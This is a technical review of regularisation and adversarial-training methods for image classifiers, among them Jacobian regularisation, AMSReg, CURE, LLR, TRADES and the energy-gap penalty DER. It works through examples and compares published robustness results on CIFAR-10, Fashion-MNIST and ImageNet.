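The Jacobian J(x) is a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per coordinate of the image. Row k is the gradient of logit k, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has a Jacobian of 10 × 3,072 numbers. To first order, a small perturbation δ changes each logit by

f_k(x + δ) − f_k(x) ≈ ∇f_k(x) · δ

If the entries of the Jacobian are small, small perturbations hardly change the logits. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, therefore trained networks to minimise the average over training images of

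L(x, y) + (λ/2) · ‖J(x)‖², where ‖J(x)‖² = Σ_k ‖∇f_k(x)‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squares of all the Jacobian's entries (its squared Frobenius norm), and λ sets its strength. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the gradients of the three logits are (2, 1), (−10, 4) and (0, −3). Their squared lengths are 5, 116 and 9, so ‖J‖² is 130.

An attacker needs to close the gap between two logits, and this penalty does restrict how fast the gaps change. If f̄ is the average of the K logits, then

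‖J(x)‖² = (1/K) Σ_{j<k} ‖∇f_j(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖² + K‖∇f̄(x)‖²

The first part measures the slopes of the gaps, and the second measures movement that all the logits share. In the example, they are 107.3 and 22.7, so most of the penalty comes from the gaps.

However, the penalty does not account for the size of the gaps between logits. Dividing every logit by ten reduces the penalty to a hundredth of its value without changing any decision. The cross-entropy loss discourages smaller logits because they make correct answers less confident, but they may still account for some of the reduction in a trained network's Jacobian.

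### Estimating the penalty with random projections

Computing the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass through the network per class, or ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Gu and Rigazio proposed this penalty as a defence against attacks in 2014 but found that it required too much computation, so they penalised each layer separately instead.

A random projection avoids most of the cost. It draws a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, forms the single number v · f(x), and computes its gradient in one backward pass. On average this gives the exact answer:

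‖J(x)‖² = K · average over v of ‖∇(v · f(x))‖²

In the example, v = (1, 0, 0) gives an estimate of 3 × 5 = 15, and the other two vectors of this kind give 348 and 27. The three estimates average 130, so a single estimate can be far off. For ten classes, the standard deviation of a single estimate is at most about 1.2 times the true value. Over a batch of 100 similar images, the errors partly cancel, leaving an error of about 12%.

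Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference on MNIST between networks trained with one projection per image and networks trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their formula for the estimate omits the factor K, although their algorithm includes it. Lin and colleagues reprinted the formula without K, so the penalty strengths in the two papers may not be comparable.

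For a DDNet on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the norm of the Jacobian on test images from 115.1 to 4.0, as intended, while clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy to 80.7% but also raised the norm to 184.2.

The evidence for robustness is harder to judge. On MNIST, the penalty alone outperformed adversarial training against PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. But the adversarial training used only FGSM, with perturbations of at most 0.01 (about 2.6/255), while the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped against random noise and Carlini-Wagner, but combining it with adversarial training gave mixed results against strong PGD attacks. On ImageNet, it helped against attacks but made no visible difference against random noise.

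### From the density gradient to AMSReg

To flatten the implied density, one would naturally penalise the squared length of its log gradient, which is the square of the approximate mass score:

‖∇ log p(x)‖² = ‖Σ_k p(k|x) ∇f_k(x)‖²

Lin and colleagues decided against this penalty because it requires double backpropagation. One backward pass finds the gradient with respect to the image, and a second finds how the squared length of that gradient depends on the network's weights.

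They noticed that the sum contains the rows of the Jacobian, each multiplied by a class probability. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the square of a sum of K numbers is at most K times the sum of their squares. Applying this to each coordinate of the image and adding up the results gives

‖∇ log p(x)‖² ≤ K Σ_k ‖p(k|x) ∇f_k(x)‖² = K‖Jʷ(x)‖²

AMSReg adds (μ/2)‖Jʷ(x)‖² to the cross-entropy loss, where μ sets the penalty's strength and Jʷ is the probability-weighted Jacobian, whose row k is p(k|x) ∇f_k(x). It uses the same random projections as before, but multiplies each entry of v by the matching class probability.

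This substitution probably saves little computation. Random projection also requires differentiating the squared length of a gradient with respect to the weights, so it needs double backpropagation. The log of the summed exponentials is a single number, like v · f(x). The exact penalty should therefore take about as much computation as one projection, without any sampling error. Lin and colleagues report no experiment with the exact penalty.

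In the two-coordinate example, the exact penalty is 4.20, ‖Jʷ‖² is 4.80, and the bound is three times that, or 14.4. The bound holds, but the weighting has a large effect on which logits the penalty restricts:

| Penalty | From class 1 (p = 0.976) | From class 2 (p = 0.018) | From class 3 (p = 0.007) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian regularisation | 5 | 116 | 9 | 130 |
| AMSReg | 4.76 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 4.80 |

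An attacker would aim for class 2, because its logit can rise fastest. This class accounts for 89% of the Jacobian penalty but less than 1% of AMSReg. When a classifier is confident, AMSReg mainly restricts the winning logit and does little to stop the others from rising.

### What AMSReg restrains besides the density

AMSReg is not purely a penalty on the slope of the density. Since log p(k|x) is f_k(x) minus the log of the summed exponentials, its gradient is ∇f_k(x) − ∇ log p(x). Multiplying by p(k|x) and rearranging gives

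p(k|x) ∇f_k(x) = ∇p(k|x) + p(k|x) ∇ log p(x)

So each row of Jʷ is the gradient of a class probability plus that probability times the gradient of the log density. The penalty is zero only if both the density and the predictions are flat.

The log-softmax classifier from the previous section implies the same density for every image, so a penalty on the density alone would be zero however easily an attack could fool the classifier. AMSReg would still penalise changes in the classifier's class probabilities. So if AMSReg makes a network more robust, we can't credit the whole improvement to a flatter density.

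In the example, though, the penalty restrains predictions only weakly. Of its total of 4.80, the density gradient contributes 4.00, the probability gradients contribute 0.10, and the interaction between them contributes 0.70. Switching to log-softmax outputs, which is a logit shift, would reduce the penalty from 4.80 to 0.10 without changing any predictions. No logit shift could reduce the Jacobian penalty below 107.3, because a shift doesn't change the slopes of the gaps between logits.

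A network can therefore reduce most of the AMSReg penalty without becoming any harder to fool. Lin and colleagues did not measure how much of the flattening in their networks came from such a shift. The class probabilities also change very little around an image the classifier labels with great confidence, even if the logits change quickly, so this part of the penalty is weakest for such images.

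### The flattest networks were not the most robust

Lin and colleagues compared AMSReg with adversarial training and Jacobian regularisation on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained every network for 200 passes through the data and chose settings that gave similar clean accuracy. The flatness score, Φ, is closer to zero when the density is flatter.

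| Dataset and network | Defence | Φ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDNet | None | −13,035.5 | 91.45% | 1.7% |
| | Adversarial training | −2,066.4 | 85.90% | 45.71% |
| | Jacobian regularisation | −1,692.6 | 86.06% | 18.31% |
| | AMSReg | −768.7 | 85.45% | 20.78% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | None | −13,974.3 | 94.69% | 0.1% |
| | Adversarial training | −1,055.0 | 85.32% | 57.48% |
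| | Jacobian regularisation | −1,945.1 | 82.28% | 14.73% |
| | AMSReg | −659.5 | 86.94% | 11.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | None | −9,435.9 | 91.53% | 0.0% |
| | Adversarial training | −1,504.0 | 89.35% | 62.64% |
| | Jacobian regularisation | −1,694.6 | 88.76% | 34.71% |
| | AMSReg | −378.1 | 89.51% | 34.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | None | −12,952.8 | 93.75% | 0.1% |
| | Adversarial training | −1,257.8 | 91.64% | 65.24% |
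| | Jacobian regularisation | −821.7 | 91.04% | 45.37% |
| | AMSReg | −482.9 | 91.29% | 46.06% |

In all four comparisons, AMSReg produced the flattest density, but adversarial training produced the most robust network. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 with AMSReg had a Φ about 21 times closer to zero than the undefended network's, yet misclassified nearly nine in ten images under attack. Adversarial training gave more than five times the robust accuracy of AMSReg. In two of the comparisons, the adversarially trained network had the steepest density of the three defended networks.

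These results contradict the idea that flatness, as measured by Φ, determines robustness. Flatness may still have a weaker effect, since every penalised network resisted the attack better than its undefended counterpart. But Jacobian regularisation and AMSReg both restrict more than the density, and they encourage smaller logits, which bring Φ closer to zero without making a network more robust.

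The CIFAR-10 figures come from the weak five-step attack described earlier, and the Fashion-MNIST figures come from a ten-step attack at 25/255. A weak attack can only make a defence look better than it is, so it can't explain AMSReg's low scores. It may have inflated the scores for adversarial training, though hardly by enough to explain its 46-point lead on the ResNet-18.

The comparison between AMSReg and Jacobian regularisation is less certain. AMSReg was ahead for two networks and behind for the other two, and the gap was never more than four points. The tables give results for only one penalty strength per method and don't show how much results vary between training runs. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AMSReg had 4.7 points more clean accuracy than Jacobian regularisation, so a stronger AMSReg penalty might have traded some of that accuracy for robustness.

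Both penalties came closer to adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10, possibly because Fashion-MNIST images have 784 coordinates rather than 3,072. This limits the advantage of a chosen perturbation over a typical random one to a factor of √784, or 28, compared with 55 on CIFAR-10. Flatness in random directions should therefore be a somewhat better guide to the worst case. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation.

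### Steeper along the FGSM direction

Lin and colleagues looked for the reason by plotting the likelihood landscape for four versions of DDNet, with the FGSM direction in place of one of the two random directions. Both penalties flattened the landscape well along the random direction, AMSReg slightly more than Jacobian regularisation. Along the FGSM direction, neither flattened it nearly as much as adversarial training did.

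They suggested that this might explain the difference in robustness, because adversarial training concentrates on the directions that attacks use. They left designing a penalty for those directions to future work.

The plots fit this explanation but don't establish the mechanism. Both penalties act on the whole gradient at each training image, and a gradient of length zero would make the density flat there in every direction, including FGSM's. The remaining gradient may be short enough to have little effect along random directions but still produce a large change along FGSM's, where thousands of small effects add up. Alternatively, the gradient may be short at the image itself but grow as an attack moves away from it, which a penalty that acts only on clean images would not address.

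### Penalising the loss instead

Other penalties act on the loss. Its gradient is

∇L(x, y) = ∇ log p(x) − ∇f_y(x)

A logit shift doesn't change this gradient, so it can't reduce the penalty. Drucker and LeCun introduced a penalty on the squared length of this gradient in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, long before researchers discovered adversarial examples in deep networks.

There is a direct link to adversarial training. If the loss were linear around the image, the most harmful perturbation within a budget of ε per coordinate would be FGSM's, and it would raise the loss by

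ε · ‖∇L(x, y)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Penalising this quantity approximates training on FGSM examples without generating any. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) cites a theorem by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann from 2020 that establishes a formal connection between penalties on the norm of the Jacobian and adversarial training. It uses this to motivate a penalty based on yet another norm.

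The approximation breaks down if the loss curves upwards. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, showed how much this matters for a classifier with two classes. Suppose that the loss is well described by a slope and a curvature, and that it can rise by c before the label changes. The straight-line distance to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

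(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

where g is the gradient of the loss and ν is its largest curvature. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this distance is close to 1 if the curvature is almost zero, but only 0.5 if ν = 4.

Their penalty, CURE, measures how much the loss gradient changes over a short step:

‖∇L(x + hz, y) − ∇L(x, y)‖²

Here h is the length of the step and z points in the FGSM direction. CURE uses this direction because it is usually close to the one in which the loss curves most sharply. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Unlike AMSReg, CURE therefore doesn't treat all directions equally.

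Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, looked for the point within the budget where the loss departs most from a straight line. If γ is the size of that departure, then for every perturbation δ within the budget,

|L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y)| ≤ |δ · ∇L(x, y)| + γ

This follows from splitting the change in the loss into a linear part and a remainder. The LLR method searches for a point and penalises γ and the linear part there. The search resembles the inner loop of adversarial training, but two steps are enough. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training with two steps gave a network with 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, while a two-step version of LLR that penalised only γ reached 44.50%.

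Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) returned to the simplest version in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained only on clean images and penalised the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient, with no search and no curvature term.

### How close these penalties come to adversarial training

The table compares each penalty with adversarial training from the same study, for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attack on LLR's CIFAR-10 network targeted each wrong class in turn.

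| Penalty | Dataset and network | Attack | Robust accuracy with penalty | Robust accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| LLR | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-8 | Multi-targeted | 52.81% | 49.79% |
| LLR | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | Untargeted | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 39.60% | 42.05% |
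| Gradient penalty | ImageNet, Swin Transformer | AutoAttack | 51.58% | 56.12% |

All of these penalties did far better relative to adversarial training than AMSReg did on CIFAR-10. LLR even beat adversarial training, though Qin and colleagues tested its ImageNet network on only 1,000 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Training that network took 7 hours, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 PGD steps. LLR lost its accuracy advantage at the larger perturbation size of 16/255, where its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training.

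CURE's accuracy under attack depends on how the network was trained. Under a stronger attack, Qin and colleagues measured 37.57% accuracy for a published CURE network and 45.43% for their own version. Their version used a smooth activation function, but they attribute most of this kind of improvement to a different learning-rate schedule.

The gradient penalty's performance on ImageNet is the most surprising result, since the penalty uses no perturbed images. Training with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with three-step PGD, with slightly higher clean accuracy (77.78% against 77.20%), and each batch took 63% as long. With a stronger penalty, robust accuracy rose to 52.48% and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

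A penalty on the loss gradient could succeed by hiding the gradients that attacks need. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also pointed out this danger, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested for it. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08. Adversarial examples made against the adversarially trained network were less effective on the penalised network than examples made against the penalised network itself, as one would expect if its gradients were informative.

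### Why the activation function matters

Earlier gradient penalties had worked poorly on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of this poor performance to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Many older networks use ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input passes zero. The Swin Transformer uses GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. To isolate the effect of the activation function, the researchers replaced the ReLU units of a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or another smooth function, SiLU, and trained each version in the same way on ImageNet.

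| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations improved adversarial training by only one or two points, but improved the gradient penalty by about 23. The proposed explanation is that training has to differentiate the penalty, which is itself made of gradients. In a ReLU network, those gradients jump between regions of the image space, so a small training step may not lower the penalty as expected. Even in smooth networks, training collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes.

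ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, and so did the DDNet of Hoffman and colleagues. If Lin and colleagues used these standard designs, they tested AMSReg in networks where gradient penalties tend to work badly, and it might have scored higher in a smooth network. Their results still show that a network can have a flatter density than an adversarially trained one and be much easier to fool.

A smoother activation is not always better, at least for adversarial training. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with adjustable activation functions. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the largest second derivative, which measures how sharply the function bends, was between 4 and 10. The standard softplus function that Qin and colleagues used (0.25) and SiLU (0.5) both bend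 more gently than that. Yu and colleagues ran each setting once and did not test gradient penalties, for which the best value may differ.

### Recent results under AutoAttack

Alternatives that take less compute than full adversarial training are still far less robust than the best defences. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested networks trained on one-step attacks, using a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Plain FGSM training gave 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The paper's own method, which changes the norm used to choose the perturbation, reached 42.43%. The gradient penalty reached 39.60%, only slightly lower, with a smaller network. Bunzel lists 75.28% for the best RobustBench model.

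The same study shows that the choice of attack affects such comparisons. Its method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD, almost nine points more than under AutoAttack. The gradient penalty's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.66% under PGD and 39.60% under AutoAttack. AMSReg and Jacobian regularisation, whose figures come from PGD, would probably also score lower under AutoAttack.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a new penalty from a compact approximation of how a network's outputs respond to its inputs. With standard settings, the penalty improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by one or two points, and the method now adjusts the penalty's weight throughout training.

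### The same slope at the image, a different slope along the attack

The two ImageNet networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues help explain what a penalty on clean images misses. At those images, the loss was equally flat in the penalised network and the adversarially trained one. Its gradient had an average length of 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 in an ordinary network, and its average curvature was similar, at 0.79 and 0.75 respectively. Yet the adversarially trained network was 4.5 points more robust.

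The difference appeared away from the clean image. The team followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to an adversarial example made with five steps of PGD. The gradient and the curvature grew along this line in both networks, but faster in the penalised one. Its loss was lower than the other network's very close to the image and higher further out. Measurements at the clean image alone would not have suggested that either network was more robust.

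This supports the second explanation for the FGSM plots, that the slope is small at the image and grows along an attack's path. The support is indirect because the measurements are of the loss rather than the implied density, and they come from a different kind of network.

Gradient size isn't the only property that affects robustness. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer so that the gradients of its logits resembled the edges in the image, without penalising their size. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.02%, compared with 0% for ordinary training. A logit shift could have produced edge-like gradients without improving robustness, but training evidently changed the predictions too.

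## Training for flatness in the direction of attack

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a penalty on clean images can still let the slope grow along an attack's path. Adversarial training trains on images from the end of that path. Several papers describe its effect on the implied density in terms of energies, and some add a penalty that keeps the energies of an image and its adversarial version close. These penalties test the density account more fairly than AMSReg does, because they act in the directions that attacks use.

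### What a training step does to the two energies

Standard adversarial training minimises the loss on the adversarial example x*. This loss equals E(x*, y) − E(x*), the joint energy of x* and the true label y minus the marginal energy of x*. The attack tends to raise the joint energy and lower the marginal energy, and the weight update that follows tends to counteract both changes.

Zhu and colleagues measured this for the joint energy over 50 training passes through CIFAR-10. The attack raised the joint energy, and the weight update then lowered it. They describe the result as a flatter energy around real images.

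Training's effect on the marginal energy depends on whether the attack succeeded. By the earlier calculation for small steps on the logits, training lowers the density of an adversarial example that the network confidently mislabels. This removes the extra density that PGD created in the wrong class. Once the network labels an attacked image correctly and confidently, further training has little effect on its density.

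This loss doesn't compare x* with the clean image x, so a logit shift could still give them very different densities. In practice, though, adversarial training seems to limit the density's slope. Yin and colleagues tracked the squared length of the energy gradient at real images, which is the square of the approximate mass score. It stayed bounded with adversarial training and exploded without it.

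### TRADES in energy terms

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that does compare the two images. It minimises

L(x, y) + β · max over x* of KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x*) )

The first term trains on the clean image. The second keeps the class probabilities from changing much under attack, and β sets the balance between the two. In 2024, Mirza and colleagues rewrote this loss in energies:

E(x, y) − E(x) + β { Σ_k p(k|x) [E(x*, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x*) }

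The last two terms inside the braces are the energy gap. According to the paper, TRADES uses them to align the adversarial energy with the clean energy, a reference that standard adversarial training lacks. The weights p(k|x) are nearly equal across the classes at the start of training, and later most of the weight falls on the class that the network predicts.

However, the formula doesn't force the energies to match. Minimising E(x) − E(x*) alone would push the gap below zero without limit, and only the joint energies prevent this. If the clean logits are (5, 1, 0) and the adversarial logits are (15, 11, 10), the energy gap is +10, but the joint energies contribute −10. The KL divergence is therefore zero, and TRADES doesn't penalise the gap.

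TRADES therefore aligns class probabilities. The marginal energies will also align if the average logit hardly changes between an image and its neighbours. That would explain why Mirza and colleagues found that the gap stayed near zero in networks trained with TRADES.

### Smaller gaps in more robust public models

Mirza and colleagues also reported that all the top models on RobustBench have a smooth marginal energy around test images. In 2025, they plotted the gaps in marginal and joint energy for eight robust CIFAR-10 models. Both gaps were closer to zero and varied less from image to image in the more robust models, though Mirza and colleagues gave no correlation coefficient.

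| Model | Extra training images | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | None | 49.25% |
| TRADES | None | 53.08% |
| AWP, which also perturbs the weights | None | 56.17% |
| MART, which emphasises misclassified images | Real | 56.29% |
| IKL, which modifies the KL divergence | None | 57.09% |
| GAIR-RST, which reweights images | Real | 59.64% |
| IKL | Generated | 67.73% |
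| Better DM, which uses a stronger diffusion model | Generated | 70.69% |

These models differ in much more than their energy gaps. IKL gained over ten points when its training set included generated images, and the extra data could have both improved robustness and narrowed the gap.

A small gap could also be a result of robustness rather than its cause, because measuring the gap requires an attack, and a failed attack has often changed the logits less than a successful one. The gap also depends on logit size. More robust networks tend to be less confident, so part of the trend may come from smaller logits.

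### Catastrophic overfitting: the gap rises

Training on one-step attacks takes much less computation than training on PGD examples, but it can fail suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few passes through the data, while accuracy on FGSM examples rises sharply. In 2025, Mirza and colleagues studied it with RS-FGSM, which takes a single FGSM step from a random starting point. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average gap E(x) − E(x*) on training images stayed near zero at first, then rose sharply when catastrophic overfitting began, which means the attacked images had become more probable on average than the clean ones under the implied density.

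Much of the rise came from "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the original images. For instance, if the FGSM step changes the logits from (5, 1, 0) to (15, 1, 0), the gap is about +10, but the network has become more confident in the correct class, so adversarial training has nothing to correct.

Just before RS-FGSM collapsed, its abnormal examples came from images with unusually high energy and high loss. This distinguished it from AAER, a version that penalizes abnormal examples and did not collapse. The number of abnormal examples doesn't explain the collapse, because RS-FGSM produced nearly as many as AAER.

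High energy isn't enough to cause collapse either. Mirza and colleagues added a term to the attack that favored high-energy images. With enough weight on this term, training produced abnormal examples with high energy and high loss but didn't collapse. With less weight, it collapsed after far fewer abnormal examples. They concluded that these examples are a symptom of distorted decision boundaries. The rise in the energy gap may also be a symptom.

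### Robust overfitting: the gap falls

Training on PGD examples usually fails more slowly, through the robust overfitting that Stutz and colleagues studied, in which accuracy on attacked test images declines. The energy gap again stays near zero for most of training, but this time it falls steeply below zero as the test error starts to rise, which means the attacked training images have become less probable than the clean ones.

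An example suggests why the sign is different. Late in training, the network classifies many training images correctly by a wide margin, even under attack. Suppose an attack changes the logits from (15, 1, 0) to (11, 3, 0). The label is still correct and the loss is only about 0.0004, but the gap is −4. An attack that doesn't change the label mostly lowers the largest logit, which lowers the implied density.

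The measurements fit this explanation. In an overfitted network, the attack changed the energy most for the training images that had the lowest energy, yet the adversarial versions of these images had very low loss. Among the eight public models, by contrast, those with smaller energy changes tended to be more robust.

MAIL-AT shows that a network can have small energy gaps without being especially robust. This training method weights each image based on how far the probability of the correct class exceeds the others. With this weighting, the energy gap stayed near zero and the network didn't overfit. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 53.36%, compared with 49.03% for standard adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it was 42.60%, almost three points lower than the standard method.

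### Weighting images by their energy

In 2024, Mirza and colleagues proposed Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT), a weighting scheme based on an image's marginal energy. The idea came from an experiment on which training images matter most. They took an adversarially trained network, picked out the correctly classified images with high energy, and trained a new network without them. This reduced robustness about as much as leaving out the misclassified images did. Most misclassified images also have high energy, which might be why MART gains from emphasising them.

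The 2024 paper reported that WEAT matched the best methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the house-number dataset, and beat them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The authors' 2025 results are more modest. With normalised weights, WEAT was 1.8 points ahead of TRADES on SVHN under AutoAttack and within half a point of it on the other three datasets.

Normalisation matters because weights below 1 also scale down the loss. If the loss is ten times smaller, weight decay is ten times stronger relative to it, and this alone can affect robustness.

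To separate the two effects, Mirza and colleagues gave correctly classified images a fixed weight of 0.00001 and misclassified ones a weight of 0.1. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy under PGD from 23.89% to 31.91%. When they normalised the weights, which removes the scaling, accuracy was 22.62%, so the whole gain appears to have come from the smaller loss. On CIFAR-10, the normalised weights still raised accuracy under PGD from 49.03% to 54.98%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 45.37% to 38.23%.

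They concluded that scaling down the loss accounts for part of the gains of methods such as MAIL-AT and WEAT. The fixed weights are much more extreme than the ones those methods normally use, so we can't tell from the experiment how large that part is for WEAT itself.

### Penalising the energy gap directly

The same 2025 paper introduced the Delta Energy Regularizer (DER), which is the most direct test so far of flattening the energy along attack directions. For each clean image and its adversarial version, it computes

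R = max( √( [E(x) − E(x*)]² + [E(x, y) − E(x*, y)]² ) − γ, 0 )

and training minimises L(x*, y) + βR. The threshold γ, usually 0.2, exempts small changes. If an attack changes the logits from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 0), with class 1 correct, the two gaps are −1.68 and −3. Their combined length is 3.44, so R is 3.24.

In one-step training, DER applies only to abnormal adversarial examples. In PGD training, it applies to every image but only in the final passes, preferably from the point where robust overfitting begins. The table compares the robust accuracy of methods under AutoAttack, using a ResNet-18 trained for perturbations of up to 8/255. Each figure is an average over three training runs, taken at the method's best checkpoint.

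| Dataset | Standard adversarial training | With DER | TRADES | WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.37% | 47.67% | 49.46% | 49.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.99% | 24.50% | 24.29% | 24.26% |
| SVHN | 44.87% | 47.31% | 48.13% | 49.93% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.87% | 18.01% | 16.90% | 17.03% |

DER improved on standard adversarial training by 1.1 to 3.5 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (from 82.43% to 82.01%) but fell by about 2.5 points on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. Preventing overfitting can't be the only reason for the improvement, because the standard method's best CIFAR-10 checkpoint was only 0.9 points better than its last one.

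DER raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.03% to 55.02% under PGD, but the gain was less than half as large under AutoAttack, the stronger test. DER also beat TRADES under PGD but lost to it under AutoAttack.

These results show that the penalty helps, but not that a flatter density is the reason. The difference between the two gaps in the formula is exactly the change in the loss:

L(x*, y) − L(x, y) = [E(x) − E(x*)] − [E(x, y) − E(x*, y)]

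DER therefore restricts the loss as well as the density. If R is zero with γ = 0.2, the attack can't have raised the loss by more than √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28. DER would penalise even a log-softmax classifier, whose implied density is the same everywhere, whenever an attack raised its loss enough. The paper's ablations don't include a penalty on the marginal gap alone, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the density.

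They do include a simpler penalty that doesn't treat energy specially, the squared difference between the clean and adversarial logits. Training with it gave 48.35% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 24.81% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than DER on both.

One possible reason is that DER hardly restricts the logits of the wrong classes while the network is confident. If an attack changes the logits from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 8, 0), the lead over class 2 shrinks from 9 to 2. But the joint energy of the correct class doesn't change and the marginal energy falls by only 0.13, so R is zero, while the squared logit difference is 49. An attack that targets class 2 would exploit this kind of change, and AutoAttack includes targeted attacks.

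DER made a bigger difference in one-step training. RS-FGSM alone collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but reached 42.88% with DER. N-FGSM, which avoids the collapse by adding stronger noise before the attack step, scored 44.57% without DER and 44.60% with it.

At 32/255, where collapse is harder to avoid, DER raised N-FGSM's CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 8.30% to 10.19%. RS-FGSM with DER reached 13.88%, and full PGD training reached 16.10%.

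### A quadratic bound on the loss

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* reaches a similar penalty without using energies. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is never more than ½. If an attack changes the logits by Δf, the loss on the adversarial example is therefore at most

L(x, y) + Δf · ∇_f L(x, y) + ¼‖Δf‖²

The method minimises this bound instead of the adversarial loss. For the change from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 0), the three terms are 0.02, 0.11 and 3.25. The bound is 3.38, nearly all of it from the squared change in the logits, while the true loss is 1.35. A change shared by all the logits also adds to this term, so the method discourages changes in the implied density too, although this isn't the paper's aim.

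On CIFAR-10, the bound raised a PGD-trained ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 49.91%, just below the 50.16% that TRADES reached in the same study. Of eight one-step methods, five improved by between 1.4 and 4.3 points and two hardly changed. The eighth, RS-FGSM, fell from 43.34% to 38.48%, and its clean accuracy from 84.32% to 71.13%.

The paper reports that the bound generally made the loss surface flatter. It attributes the failure with RS-FGSM to the poor adversarial examples this method often produces, which cause the bound to smooth the loss around perturbations that don't matter. If so, flattening helps only when training has found directions that a strong attack would use.

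### Fitting the density and training adversarially together

Another way to use the density is to train a classifier adversarially while fitting its implied density to real images. Zhu and colleagues added adversarial examples to JEM's training. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the resulting CIFAR-10 network had 85.16% accuracy on clean images but only 28.43% under AutoAttack. Its generated images had an FID of 38.24 (lower is better), about the same as JEM's.

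The hybrid of Jiang and colleagues adds a term that links each clean image to its adversarial version:

log p(x, x*, y) = log p(y | x, x*) + log p(x* | x) + log p(x)

The first term is adversarial classification, and the last fits the density. For the middle term, training searches near each clean image for a point with high energy, then reduces the difference in energy between that point and the clean image. The method builds on SADA-JEM and reached 90.39% clean accuracy, 66.30% accuracy under AutoAttack and an FID of 27.42. The paper's introduction gives the AutoAttack figure as 68.76%, but its results table lists that number under PGD.

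An experiment with the JEM++ version added the terms one at a time:

| Terms in training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial classification only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| With energy alignment | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| With energy alignment and density fitting | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

Aligning the energies added 1.7 points of robust accuracy, and fitting the density added none. The 1.7 points may overstate the effect of alignment, because the network without it collapsed after 41 of the planned 100 passes and so trained for less time.

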